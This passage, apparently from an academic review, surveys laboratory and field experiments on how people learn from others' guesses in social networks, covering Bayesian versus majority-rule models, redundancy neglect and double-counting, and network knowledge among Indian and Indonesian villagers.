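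The networks built from large cliques had the opposite pattern. They matched the complete network when most signals were right and often failed when the signals were closely split. Some of these failures would have occurred even with perfect reasoning. In the symmetric core–periphery network, suppose six members of the core draw white and the other 12 people draw blue. Each member of the core sees at least six white signals and at most four blue ones, so the core settles on white and everyone outside copies it. Knowing the network's structure doesn't help, because no one in the core can see more than one outsider. With 70% accurate signals, Bayesians would fail in this way in about 2% of games.

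When the majorities in the two linked cliques conflict, the two people who connect them need to tell each other how strong their majorities are, but they can communicate only a guess of "white" or "blue". Each could in principle infer the strength of the other side's majority from the fact that the other connector hasn't switched yet. Bayesians would eventually get the right answer this way. The participants did not seem to reason like this, since connectors who disagreed and later changed their guesses did not become more accurate.

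### A centre with nothing of its own to report

If people in the centre cling to their own signals, taking those signals away might help everyone. Agranov and colleagues tested this with six more sessions on the one-gatekeeper network. They gave everyone else the same signals as in the original games but gave the gatekeeper none, and they told all the players about this.

Gatekeepers whose first guess was in the minority now switched 90% of the time, up from 59%. Other people also trusted them more. People who saw only the gatekeeper and disagreed with her copied her more often, by about 15 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. Among clique members who disagreed with her, those who were also in the minority among their own neighbours copied her more often, by about 34 points, but those in the local majority did not. The share of games in which everyone with a wrong signal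 learned the right answer, and nobody was misled, rose from 12% to 19%. The share in which most people ended up wrong fell from 12% to 7%.

A Bayesian gatekeeper could not have benefited from losing a signal. In the experiment, gatekeepers without a signal did as well in the long run as those with a correct one, and much better than those with a wrong one. The comparison was not randomised, because the new sessions were held online with students from a different university. But the gatekeepers improved in the cases where under-reaction had hurt their performance, which is hard to attribute to a change of venue.

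### Why a mixture of the two models doesn't fit either

Chandrasekhar and colleagues' estimates assume that a group is a mixture of Bayesians and people who follow the majority. Such a mixture can explain a behaviour only if at least one of the two types would behave that way. In the second round, both types would switch to the local majority, so no mixture of them predicts that between 38% and 65% of the people in the minority will refuse to switch.

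The third round allows a sharper test. Agranov and colleagues took people with at least two contacts who had behaved as both models predict in the first two rounds, and sorted their next decisions by what each model predicted:

| Which model predicts a switch | People who switched |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.8% |
| Only the majority rule | 5.1% |
| Only the Bayesian model | 32.8% |
| Both | 42.1% |

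These people responded much more to Bayesian reasons for switching than to a local majority. But even when both models predicted a switch, most of them did not switch.

Simple repairs to the models also fail. An averager could give extra weight to her own guess, so that she switches only when enough neighbours disagree with her. Every majority that persuades her should then be larger than every majority that doesn't. Only 65 of the 398 people for whom Agranov and colleagues could compare the two fit this pattern. Grimm and Mengel's version, in which people trust themselves more when their neighbours are linked to one another, wrongly implies that the person at the centre of a star network will always follow the majority. No set of weights fixed in advance can explain why people trusted a neighbour more after seeing him change his mind.

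Another possibility is that people dislike switching. Suppose that a correct guess is worth 1 and changing one's guess costs *c*. Someone who thinks that the other answer is right with probability *p* will switch only if

$$p-c>1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1+c}{2}$$

A cost of 0.4 would make people wait until they were 70% sure that they were wrong. But someone who resists odds of 60 to 1 is more than 98% sure that she is wrong, so the cost would have to be almost as large as the prize. Agranov and colleagues therefore suggest that the cost depends on the strength of the evidence and on whether others are watching. This may well be right, but such a flexible cost could fit many patterns, and they have not yet tested the idea.

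### Comparing the two experiments

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Chandrasekhar and colleagues tested which of two models better predicts people's choices when the models' predictions differ, while Agranov and colleagues tested whether people choose as both models predict when the predictions are the same. The majority rule can therefore predict choices better than the other model in the first test and still describe people's behavior poorly.

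In the second round, about 13% of guesses went against a clear local majority, both in the seven-person networks and in the complete network of 18 people. Agranov and colleagues found that nearly all such errors came from people who would have had to change their minds to follow the majority. If the same was true of the villagers and the Mexican students, the errors that Chandrasekhar and colleagues treated as random slips were largely under-reaction to other people's guesses.

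Under-reaction could also explain part of what looked like the majority rule. A clan whose members all keep their first guess stays wrong just as a clan of majority followers does, and someone who never switches also fails to copy a better-informed neighbour. But under-reaction can't explain why the villagers so often changed their guesses when a Bayesian would have kept hers. They were giving weight to neighbours' guesses that contained nothing new.

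It is harder to explain why the Mexican students did this about 60% of the time, while the participants in the 18-person networks switched only 5% of the time when the majority rule alone predicted it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the tests cover different situations. Education is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since both groups were mostly university students. Practice may matter more, because the Mexican students played one game on each of three networks, whereas Agranov and colleagues' participants played ten games on the same one. Behaviour was much noisier in their pilot sessions, where the network changed from game to game.

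Network size doesn't seem to shift people's behaviour consistently towards either model. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Choi and colleagues with networks of 40 people, in which the majority rule fitted the overall results much better than the Bayesian model. Between 25% and 30% of participants stuck to their own signal throughout, which neither model predicts.

### What a displayed network leaves out

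People who neglect redundancy with a map of the network in front of them would presumably neglect it without one. The map may still have made a difference, but we can't tell from these experiments because every participant had one. It may also have drawn people's attention to the links, as pointing out the overlap did for Enke and Zimmermann's participants, and a villager who has never seen a drawing of her network gets no such reminder.

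These experiments also can't show how people form beliefs about links they can't see. Even people who see the whole network can be unsure what others do with the information they get. The experiment with the uninformed gatekeeper shows that this uncertainty matters. Participants saw the same network in both versions, but they were more willing to copy her when they knew she had no signal of her own.

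People reported only their guesses, not how sure they were. Some of those who appeared to imitate too little in the third round may therefore have become less sure without changing their guess, although a Bayesian in their position would have changed it.

The results about large networks remain theoretical. In a seven-person game that lasts six rounds, a "stuck" clan is one whose members hadn't changed their minds by the end. They were anonymous, received at most one signal each, and could communicate only by naming a colour. Outside the laboratory, they would have longer to talk, could receive new evidence and could ask one another why they believed what they did.

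## Laboratory experiments in which the network is hidden or only partly described

Every participant in the experiments described so far saw the network, so we can't tell from the results how much seeing it helped. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, showed the network to some groups and not to others.

### The same networks with more or less information

Their groups had seven members, connected in a star, a circle or a kite. Each person received a signal that was right with probability 4/7, then guessed the state in every round while seeing their neighbours' guesses. In the first condition, people knew only who their own neighbours were. In the second, they also knew how many members of the group had one link, how many had two, and so on. In the third, they saw the whole network. According to Agranov and colleagues, the experimenters used two arrangements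 of signals, each with four right signals and three wrong ones. The pooled evidence therefore always favoured the true state, but only slightly. Someone who saw all seven signals and treated them as independent draws would have been 57% sure of the answer.

The plain DeGroot rule has fixed weights, so the same signals should lead to the same guesses in all three conditions. Any systematic difference between the conditions is evidence against the rule.

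Grimm and Mengel did find that what people knew about the network affected the share of correct guesses. In *Networks in the laboratory*, a survey of such experiments, Choi, Gallo and Kariv (2015) describe the effect as more correct guesses in some networks when people knew more about them. Grimm and Mengel's experiment is the closest laboratory test so far of Lobel and Sadler's prediction that information spreads better when people can see one another's connections, although Lobel and Sadler's theory concerns sequential learning.

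The effect doesn't show that people reasoned like Bayesians, because on the star, Bayesians who trusted one another's reasoning would make the same guesses in all three conditions. The person at the centre knows all seven signals after the first round. From the third round on, a person at the edge can't do better than copy her only contact, whatever the rest of the network looks like, so a map would change how sure she is but not what she guesses.

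On the star and the circle, the second condition also reveals the whole network. If one person has six links and the other six have one each, the network must be a star. If all seven have two links and the group is connected, it must be a circle. A Bayesian would learn nothing more from the map, so if people guess better on these two networks once they see it, the map must have helped them reason.

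### Good predictions for individuals and poor ones for groups

The DeGroot rule matched more individual guesses than the Bayesian model did. Choi and colleagues report that in a 2014 version of the paper, which covered five networks, people followed the DeGroot rule 80% to 98% of the time when the two models made different predictions for their position. Yet in the published version, each model correctly predicted only about 25% to 30% of the beliefs groups settled on.

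A rule that describes most individual guesses well can still describe most groups badly, because small departures accumulate. Suppose each of seven people follows a rule 95% of the time. Over four rounds they make 28 guesses, and all 28 will match the rule only about 24% of the time. This calculation is too pessimistic because many departures have no lasting effect, but a single one can change the outcome in a group split four to three.

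Grimm and Mengel then estimated a larger class of rules. The rule they proposed uses a person's *clustering coefficient*, the proportion of pairs of her neighbours who are linked to each other. The higher it is, the more weight she gives to herself and the less to her neighbours, who still get equal weights. Suppose she has four neighbours. Under the plain rule, each of the five guesses, including her own, gets a fifth of the weight, so she changes her mind if three neighbours disagree with her. If her neighbours are mostly linked to each other and she raises her own weight to 40%, each neighbour gets 15%, and she changes her mind only if all four disagree.

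People who behave like this do allow for redundancy, because friends who all know one another probably share some of their information. The adjusted rule also did better than both standard models on two other networks. But in the star and the circle, nobody's contacts are linked to one another, so the adjusted rule makes the same predictions as the plain rule and can't explain any effect the map had there.

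A Bayesian would also differ by not discounting first guesses, which are independent even among close friends because nobody has heard anyone yet. In later rounds, she would ignore some neighbours completely and follow others. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2023 brain-imaging experiment by Jiang and colleagues in which people seemed to make a similar distinction. From the third round on, their brain activity indicated that they gave more weight to well-connected neighbours, which a rule that weights all neighbours equally doesn't allow.

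### People who know only their neighbours

In *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*, Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021) define simple learners by three axioms. Under the *Markov property*, a person's next guess depends only on the guesses she saw in the previous round. Under *stationarity*, she responds to the same guesses in the same way in every round. Under *locality*, she ignores the network beyond her own neighbourhood. A Bayesian can violate all three because she remembers earlier rounds, knows that a neighbour's second guess contains different information from his first, and takes into account whom he listens to.

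Earlier versions of the paper included an experiment in which groups of five or seven people received signals that were right two times out of three and guessed for a fixed number of rounds, knowing only their own neighbours. This design can test the first two axioms, for example by checking whether people respond the same way to the same guesses in the second and fifth rounds. It is a poor test of locality because participants were never given a description of the network that they could respond to. Grimm and Mengel's comparison between conditions does test locality, and their participants violated it.

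Choi and colleagues report that in the 2013 version, participants' decisions did not satisfy three properties that a class of non-Bayesian rules needs to produce consensus, which may explain why the groups didn't converge. In *Quasi-Bayesian Observational Learning*, Neri (2014) nevertheless found strong evidence for quasi-Bayesian updating, in which people treat every guess as if it reflected only the guesser's private signal. This evidence doesn't distinguish quasi-Bayesian updating from DeGroot averaging, because both rules follow the majority when there are two possible states and all signals are equally strong. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to use signals of different strengths or ask people how confident they are.

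The theory in the 2021 paper suggests that a map of the network may not help people who use simple rules, even if they take it into account. Mueller-Frank and Neri let the rule depend on the whole network but keep it the same from round to round, and find that learning can still fail on a star. Suppose the six people at the edge always copy the centre, and the centre always follows the majority. Four of the seven signals are right, but the centre's is wrong. In the second round, the centre switches to the right answer, while everyone at the edge copies its wrong first guess. In the third round, the centre sees six wrong guesses and switches back, while the people at the edge copy its right answer, and they keep swapping like this forever.

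The people at the edge need to wait a round before they copy, and those at the centre need to stop listening after the first guesses, so both have to change their rule over time. Mueller-Frank and Neri prove that if people can do this and also use the map, some set of rules leads everyone to the right answer in any connected network with a large enough clique. For a million people, a clique of 21 is enough.

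### Forty people who know the odds

Someone who sees only her neighbours has to guess what the rest of the network is like. Dasaratha and He told their participants how likely each possible network was. In 2017 they recruited 1,040 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, after excluding 375 others who failed a comprehension test.

People in groups of 40 took turns guessing whether the state was "left" or "right". Private signals were normally distributed around −1 or +1, depending on the state, with a standard deviation of 2, so a person who used only her own signal would be right 69% of the time. The screen showed her the probability her signal implied. She then saw each earlier guess with probability 25% in the sparse networks and 75% in the dense ones. The experiment included 130 groups for each type of network, and each person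 took part in ten groups, always in the same position.

Participants knew their own place in the order, whose guesses they were seeing and the probability of a link, but not whose guesses the others had seen. For example, the 19th player in a dense network might see the guesses of players 1 and 4 and know only that player 4 had a 75% chance of having seen player 1's guess.

The table gives the accuracy of the last eight people in each group, the measure Dasaratha and He chose before collecting data. The last row comes from a second experiment, described below.

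| | Sparse network (25%) | Dense network (75%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Prediction for naive agents | 88% | 78% |
| Prediction for rational agents | – | at least 97% |
| Participants whose contacts had seen nobody | 68.2% | 72.5% |

People in the sparse networks saw a third as many guesses as those in the dense networks but did better. Seeing others' guesses improved their performance by 8.7 percentage points over using only their own signals, compared with 4.1 points in the dense networks. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

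The rational model can't produce this difference. Dasaratha and He could not calculate exactly what 40 rational people would do, so they considered people who use only their own signal and the guess of the most recent person they can see. If everyone in a dense network did this as well as possible, the 33rd person would be right 96.8% of the time and the 40th 97.5%. Full Bayesians would do at least as well. A sparse network could therefore improve accuracy by only about three percentage points, far too little for the gains to double. The strategy doesn't require anyone to know who saw whom, so people could do this well without knowing the network.

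The theory of naive agents, by contrast, predicts the direction of the difference, because dense links give the first few people too much influence. Other details fit this explanation. People in positions 10 to 20 were right slightly more often in dense networks (73.2%) than in sparse ones (72.2%), and density made no significant difference to accuracy averaged over all 40 positions. Dense networks also produced more groups in which nearly everyone was right or a large number were wrong. Each misleading signal among the first eight people lowered the accuracy of the last eight by 2.5 percentage points more in dense networks than in sparse ones, though this estimate is imprecise.

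The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The last eight people went against their own signals about equally often in the two treatments, 138 times in sparse networks and 136 times in dense ones, out of 1,040 guesses in each. They were right in 82% of those cases in sparse networks and 71% in dense ones. Going against their signals therefore raised their accuracy by 8.5 percentage points in sparse networks and 5.6 in dense ones. The rest of the gap in accuracy between the treatments was luck in the draws, since these participants' own signals were right 69.4% of the time in sparse networks and 67.7% in dense ones. Other people's guesses thus improved accuracy about one and a half times as much in sparse networks as in dense ones, less than the doubling in the headline result.

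### A version without shared sources

People might also do badly in dense networks because long lists of guesses confuse them. To check this, Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment in 2020 with 624 people. The first 32 people in each group saw nobody's guesses. Of the other 16, eight saw each of those 32 guesses with probability 25% and eight with probability 75%, and none saw the guesses of anyone else in the 16. The guesses they saw all depended on the state but were otherwise independent. This time the people who saw more guesses were more accurate, at 72.5% against 68.2%. Under the registered plan, both sets of late participants received the same private signals, so the kind of luck just described can't explain the difference.

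More guesses therefore help when they are independent and hurt when they overlap, as one would expect if people fail to allow for the overlap. Accuracy levels are not comparable between the two experiments. The first 32 people in the second experiment had to pass only one comprehension question, and they followed their own signals 82% of the time, compared with 94% for people in the first position in the original experiment.

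They were also a valuable source that participants hardly used. If their mistakes were unrelated to the strength of their signals, about 62% of their guesses were right. A Bayesian who saw eight such guesses, the average number in the sparse version, would be right about 80% of the time, and one who saw 24 about 90%. Participants in the sparse version did slightly worse than they would have by using only their own signals.

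Late participants in the main experiment showed the same reluctance. They overruled their own signals in only 13% of their guesses, but to be right 97% of the time, they would have had to do so in almost 30%. Under-reaction to others probably explains much of their distance from the rational benchmark, and redundancy neglect probably explains the difference between sparse and dense networks. Dasaratha and He acknowledge that they can't tell from their results how complete the neglect was. Partial neglect could produce the same pattern, and so could a mixture of naive people and rational people who wrongly believe that everyone else is rational.

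### The prior that the experimenter doesn't observe

In a hidden network, a Bayesian's guess depends on what she thought the network might look like before the game began. If *h* is everything she has seen and π(*G*) is the probability she initially gave to network *G*, her odds on blue are

$$\frac{P(\text{blue}\mid h)}{P(\text{red}\mid h)}=\frac{\sum_G \pi(G)\,P(h\mid \text{blue},G)}{\sum_G \pi(G)\,P(h\mid \text{red},G)}$$

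when blue and red start out equally likely. The experimenter knows *h* but not π. In a group of seven, a person who knows only her own links could be in any of 32,768 networks.

Suppose Ida draws a blue ball as her signal, and each person's signal is right 4/7 of the time. She has two contacts, Jon and Kim. Jon guesses "blue" and Kim guesses "red", and both repeat their guesses in the second round. Ida knows that Jon has no other contacts. If Kim has none either, her second guess adds no information, because her red signal and Ida's blue one cancelled out and she kept her first answer. Ida then has two blue signals against one red, and should be 57% sure of blue. If Kim has three other contacts, she stayed with "red" after seeing five signals, most of which must have been red. Ida should then be only 46% sure of blue and switch to "red".

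If Ida doesn't know which is true, she should switch only if she initially gave Kim more than an 80% chance of having the three extra contacts. If she stays with "blue", she may be a Bayesian who thinks Kim is poorly connected, but she may also be following the majority or just be slow to change her mind. A researcher who assumes the wrong prior could classify a Bayesian as naive, or the reverse.

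Grimm and Mengel's experiment therefore compares the two models most reliably in the condition with the full map. Agranov and colleagues report that in this condition, the DeGroot rule did about as well as the Bayesian model for groups and better for individuals. The finding that information matters doesn't depend on the prior, because it comes from comparing participants with one another and not with the calculated choices of a Bayesian.

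Chandrasekhar and colleagues object that the experiments with hidden networks also leave out people's uncertainty about whether others are Bayesian or naive, which can greatly change what a Bayesian should do. If Ida thinks that Kim never changes her mind, she learns nothing from Kim's second guess, however many contacts Kim has. To work out what Ida should do, a researcher would need to know her priors about both the network and how others learn.

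### How to measure beliefs about the network

Some tests work whatever people believe about the network, such as checking whether someone with only one contact copies that contact from the third round on. In an experiment by Agranov and colleagues, people who saw the whole network still copied better-informed neighbours too rarely. Running a star game without the map would show whether people copy even less when they can't see that the centre is well connected.

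Experimenters can also supply the prior, as Dasaratha and He did when they announced the probability of a link. With 40 people, the exact Bayesian answer was still out of reach, but it is easy to calculate for three. In the example of Ann, Bob and Carol, an experimenter could announce the chance that Bob copies Ann's guess instead of using his own ball. After hearing both say "blue", a Bayesian Carol should report these beliefs:

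| Announced chance that Bob copies | Belief that the bag is blue | Belief that Bob copied |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 10% | 82% | 16% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |
| 90% | 71% | 94% |
| 100% | 70% | 100% |

Someone who neglects redundancy would say 84% in every row, and an averager would say 70%. Asking people about the network and comparing their answers with the last column can reveal an error that is hard to detect from their beliefs about the state. Suppose Carol takes the announced 50% into account but doesn't realise that agreement is a sign of copying. She would be 77% sure of blue, which is too close to the correct 75% for most experiments to detect the difference. But she would still say that Bob had a 50% chance of having copied, when the right answer is 63%.

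If the experimenter doesn't announce the odds, she can ask participants to estimate them before the game, pay for accuracy, and work out what each person should do given their own answers. The questions have to cover combinations of links. In Breza and colleagues' model, agent 0 thinks each follower has a 50% chance of having heard agent 1. She fails to learn because she thinks either all the followers heard agent 1 or none did. If she thought their sources were independent, she could learn, but she would still answer 50% for each follower. An experimenter who asked about one link at a time could not tell these beliefs apart.

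Such questions may also change behaviour, since Enke and Zimmermann's participants did much better once something drew their attention to the overlap. A control group that plays without answering them would show whether they do. The experimenter could also replace the neighbours with computers that follow an announced rule, which would remove doubts about other people's reasoning.

It may also help to record what participants look at. Choi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment on cooperation in which Gallo and Yan tracked participants' mouse movements. Participants actively used a map of the full network. The map did not change the overall level of cooperation, but together with information about everyone's past behaviour, it helped cooperators find one another and form a separate community. A map could similarly change whom people listen to in a learning experiment without changing the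 share of correct guesses.

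## Surveys and field experiments

Experimenters can decide how much of the network their participants see, but outside the laboratory, people know only what they have picked up from living in it. Breza and colleagues tried to measure how much people know about their own networks.

### What villagers know about their own network

In 2012 their research team mapped 75 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, asking 89% of more than 16,500 households about twelve kinds of relationship, such as visiting, lending money and giving advice. In 2015 they went back and gave each of 4,554 villagers five pairs of other people, asking whether the two people in each pair socialised, lent each other money or went to each other for advice. Villagers could answer yes, no or "don't know".

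Villagers answered "don't know" 46% of the time. About 20% of all their answers and 37% of their guesses were correct. (One passage of the paper gives 20% as the accuracy of the guesses alone, but the tables show that this figure counts "don't know" as wrong.) Most of the "don't knows" came from villagers who did not know at least one of the two people. Villagers who knew both guessed 84% of the time.

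Those who guessed said "yes" far too often. According to the paper's tables, villagers gave the right answer for 57% of the pairs that had a link and 7% of those that did not. These two rates would average to 24%, not 20%, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Either way, someone who always said "no" would have been right about 66% of the time. Breza and colleagues calculate that the answers imply at least 38% more links than the villages had. Some apparent mistakes may reflect friendships that began after 2012.

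The averages also depend on which pairs the researchers chose. They aimed to ask each villager about one pair at each of five distances, from one step away in the network to five or more. This shows how knowledge changes with distance, but the pairs are not typical of a village. About 34% of them were linked, compared with about 10% of all possible pairs, since the average household had links to about 20 of the 195 others. If the published accuracy rates held for pairs drawn at random, villagers would answer correctly about 12% of the time.

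Villagers knew much less about pairs who were further from them in the network. For linked pairs, each extra step between the villager and the pair lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 11 percentage points. Breza and colleagues used a statistical procedure to pick the best predictors of what people knew, and it kept network distance and caste but dropped how far the villager lived from the pair. They take this as a sign that people learn about the network through their own contacts. Earlier work they mention includes Friedkin's 1983 finding that professors at Chicago and Columbia were less likely to know about a colleague's current research if he was further from them in the network. They also mention Krackhardt, who argued in 1987 that researchers should record how people perceive a network as well as the network itself.

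Local leaders may not know much more. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2016), in *Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information*, obtained lists of every household's relatives from leaders in ten Indonesian hamlets. The leaders' lists included only a third of the relatives that households themselves had named some years earlier.

People who can't describe a network's links may still know something useful about it. Alatas and colleagues cite work by Banerjee, Chandrasekhar, Duflo and Jackson, who asked villagers whom to tell first if they wanted news to spread. The villagers named a few people who were in fact central. Someone who knows who is central can suspect a common source when her neighbours agree, although she can't tell which of them heard from that source.

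The Karnataka survey does not show whether people reason about links as a Bayesian would. Someone who gives a link a probability of 40% might well answer "don't know", but so might someone who has never thought about it, and Breza and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. They also asked about lasting relationships, whereas detecting redundancy requires knowing who talked to whom about the particular issue.

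### The treasure hunt

Mobius, Phan and Szeidl (2015), in *Treasure Hunt*, recorded such conversations. In May 2006 they invited students at a private American university to play an online game, and 789 took part. The game had three questions with two possible answers each, such as whether Julius Caesar or Napoleon had found a treasure. Anyone who got all three right won cinema tickets, so nobody lost by helping a friend. Each student received a suggested answer to each question as her private signal, which was right with probability 57.5%, independently of the other signals. The students knew only that most players would receive the right suggestion and that talking to other players would be a good idea.

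The game lasted four days, and students could log in and change their answers as often as they liked. Each time, they named the people they had talked to about the game and earned 25 cents for every person who also named them. The researchers used the login times to estimate the order of the conversations. If Max talked to Nina before he heard from Lena, he could not have passed Lena's signal on to Nina in that conversation.

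According to a 2004 friendship survey, only 28% of the recorded conversations were between friends, and another 19% were between friends of friends. Some of the other pairs may have become friends after the survey, but conversations also depended much more on living in nearby dormitories. Even a perfect record of friendships would therefore have been a poor guide to who had heard whom.

Talking improved the students' accuracy. Across all students, 55.0% of signals and 61.3% of final answers were right. For the 370 students with at least one recorded conversation, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 67.0%. Such a student had about 26 people within two steps of her in the network, and pooling that many signals correctly would have made her right about 78% of the time, well above the 67.0% achieved.

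Mobius and colleagues estimated how much each person's signal affected the final answers of people at different distances in the network. Relative to a student's own signal, a conversation partner's signal had a weight of 0.40 and a partner's partner's had 0.11. They found no clear effect beyond two steps. Signals from two steps away still accounted for 4.0 of the 10.3 percentage points gained, compared with 4.9 for direct partners, because students had nearly three times as many people at two steps as at one.

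### Tagging against double-counting

Students who double-count should be influenced more by people whose signals can reach them by several routes. For example, Lena might tell both Max and Nina about her signal, and Max might later pass it on to Nina, who then counts it twice.

In the raw results, extra routes made no consistent difference to the influence of direct partners, as one would expect if students kept track of each signal's source. But the influence of people two steps away rose steadily with the number of routes, as if students counted the same signals more than once.

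Mobius and colleagues explain this by imperfect transmission. They assume that students always share their own signals but pass on someone else's only with probability *r*. More routes then give a distant signal more chances to arrive at all, even if nobody counts it twice. Let *o* be the weight a student gives to another person's signal relative to her own, and *l* the number of extra two-step routes. The average influence of another person is then

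$$\text{tagging:}\quad o\ \text{ (direct)},\qquad o\left[1-(1-r)^{1+l}\right]\ \text{ (two steps)}$$

$$\text{double-counting:}\quad o(1+rl)\ \text{ (direct)},\qquad o\,r\,(1+l)\ \text{ (two steps)}$$

The table compares the estimated influences with what these formulas give for *o* = 0.41 and *r* = 0.20, the values that fit best with tagging.

| Extra routes | Direct partners: estimate | Tagging | Double-counting | Two steps away: estimate | Tagging | Double-counting |
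|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 4 or more | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The evidence against double-counting comes mainly from direct partners. For those with four or more extra routes, double-counting predicts an influence of 0.74, nearly four standard errors above the estimate. The results for people two steps away fit either model, and the last estimate is closer to double-counting but imprecise. Double-counting fits worse overall even with the values of *o* and *r* that suit it best.

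Mobius and colleagues also estimated a mixture of the two models, in which a signal that a student hears *m* times counts as

$$\lambda m+(1-\lambda)$$

signals. Tagging corresponds to λ = 0 and full double-counting to λ = 1. Their most precise method, which uses every student's decisions, gave λ = 0.04 with a standard error of 0.06 or 0.12, depending on whether they restricted λ to the range from 0 to 1. This rules out full double-counting but leaves room for a milder form. In Eyster and Rabin's theory even mild neglect can mislead a long line of people, but signals that travel only two steps have little chance to build up.

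One result points the other way. When two students reported talking more than once, the weight on the partner's signal rose from 0.39 to 0.64, although the second conversation may have added nothing new. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Students may also have been more likely to name a partner again if they remembered his signal. Only about 6% of conversation links involved repeat conversations, so Mobius and colleagues left these repeats out of the main analysis.

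### Why conversation might differ from the laboratory

In the laboratory, the Indian villagers who guessed the colour of a bag kept responding to neighbours who had no new information. Mobius and colleagues suggest two reasons why their students did better. First, the villagers could communicate only a guess, while the students could pass on individual signals and say whose they were. Second, the villagers' guesses always reached every neighbour, while the students heard few second-hand signals and so had less to keep track of.

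The first explanation needs some refinement, because most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants failed to correct fully for a common source even though they could see it. But the reports in that experiment were averages, whereas the students could pass on a signal whole, and a listener who had already heard it could ignore it. Conversation may therefore help by letting people keep pieces of evidence separate. This would be harder with opinions about a politician or a restaurant, because people usually combine their evidence into an overall opinion before passing it on.

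The students also had little opportunity to double-count. If go-betweens pass on one signal in five, a common acquaintance repeats a direct partner's signal only 0.2 times on average. Mobius and colleagues therefore expect the bias to be stronger on topics that people discuss more. In the experiment by Dasaratha and He, people who saw more of one another's guesses learned less from them, but they could not tag sources. The treasure hunt did not vary how much students talked or what they could say, so its results can't separate the two explanations. A direct test would let some groups talk freely and others exchange only their current answers.

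The students in the field experiment gave a direct partner's signal only about 40% as much weight as their own, although they had no reason to think their own signals were better than anyone else's. Agranov and colleagues' laboratory participants also gave too little weight to other people's guesses.

### What Indonesian villagers know about their neighbours' wealth

Alatas and colleagues studied how well people know which of their neighbours are poor, a subject they might discuss for years. In each of 631 hamlets in Indonesia, averaging 53 households, they surveyed eight randomly chosen households and the hamlet head. Each respondent ranked the other eight households from best-off to poorest. The researchers compared the rankings with each household's spending and with where it placed itself on a ladder from poor to rich.

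Respondents failed to rank pairs of households correctly 52% of the time when their answers were checked against spending, and 46% of the time when checked against the households' own view. These figures count "don't know", which was 19% of answers, as an error. Among the comparisons people did make, 36% were wrong by spending and 27% by the households' own view. Part of this error may come from the researchers' measure of spending.

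Respondents with more links made fewer mistakes. They were 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points less likely to misjudge two households' spending when both were one step away instead of three. This difference shrinks to about 1.5 points in comparisons within a hamlet, and is no longer clearly distinguishable from zero in comparisons of the same respondent's answers about near and distant households. Alatas and colleagues acknowledge that well-connected people may also see how others live without hearing about it through the network.

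They explain the pattern with a model in which news about a household's wealth passes from neighbour to neighbour, becoming less accurate and more out of date at each step. People pass on only the latest news, and stay silent once it is too unreliable. Because people treat everything they hear as independent, they double-count. The model's agents need to know only how far each neighbour is from the household in question. Full Bayesians would have to allow for every route the news could have taken, and a typical hamlet has about 80 trillion routes between two households.

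The model correctly predicts that better-connected hamlets know more. When two hamlets' households were ranked from least to most connected, and one hamlet had at least as many links at every point in the ranking, it was 12 to 17 percentage points less likely than the other to have the higher error rate. But this does not show that people double-count, because news would also spread better in those hamlets if everyone tagged it. Alatas and colleagues assumed double-counting based on laboratory evidence and a 2014 field study by Bai and colleagues, and did not test it against an alternative.

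The researchers also studied a cash-transfer programme, randomly assigning hamlets to have recipients chosen either by a public meeting or by a statistical formula. In hamlets where the model predicted that news would spread well, the meetings' choices matched households' own view of their poverty better than the formula's did. When the researchers judged poverty by spending, they found no clear difference. They did not assign the networks at random, so something else about well-connected hamlets could explain why their meetings did better.

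### Field evidence on people who start with no opinion

Many Indonesian villagers had nothing to say about a given neighbour, like the uninformed agents in the model of Banerjee and colleagues. But in that model several seeds start with different signals, whereas news about a household's wealth starts only with that household. The treasure hunt had no uninformed participants, since everyone had a signal from the start.

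Banerjee and colleagues use microcredit to support their assumption that people start out uninformed. Most borrowers had never heard of such loans before a branch opened nearby, and one lender deliberately told opinion leaders first and relied on them to spread the news. The example does not show how people later combine conflicting opinions, and Banerjee and colleagues rely on simulations for that. In the working-paper version, a quarter of the Karnataka village networks lost 33% or more of the seeds' information, and another quarter lost 13% or less. A field experiment could give conflicting signals to a few people in villages from each of these groups and test whether the outcomes differ as predicted.

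### Missing conversations and unseen messages

Chandrasekhar and Jackson (2025), in *Experimenting with Networks*, point out that field researchers often can't control or even know who influences whom. People forget contacts, tire of long surveys or prefer not to answer, and the resulting errors can distort the conclusions. In the treasure hunt, even students with no recorded conversations improved by 2.7 percentage points, so some had probably had conversations that neither side reported.

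Unreported conversations could also explain the rising influence of people two steps away. Two students who share five acquaintances are quite likely to have talked to each other, even if neither said so. The researchers would then classify a direct partner as someone two steps away. In the table, people two steps away with four or more extra routes had an influence of 0.41, the same as a typical direct partner, as we would expect if most of them had been direct partners.

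Mobius and colleagues know who reported talking but not what they said, so they have to infer both how often signals arrived and how listeners counted them. These are nearly impossible to separate for signals from two steps away. If go-betweens pass on 20% of signals and listeners tag each signal by source so that repeats count only once, a signal with one, two or three routes to the listener has 0.20, 0.36 or 0.49 of a direct partner's influence. If go-betweens pass on 18% and listeners double-count repeats, the figures are 0.18, 0.36 and 0.54. These differences are far too small for the experiment to detect.

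The case for tagging therefore rests on the results for direct partners, and even these results have a weakness, because the experiment randomized the signals but not the number of routes between two students. Students with many acquaintances in common also had many conversation partners and may have paid less attention to each one, which could have hidden a tendency to double-count. Recording the messages, for instance by having people play through a chat program, would show which signals each person received and whether the sender named the source.

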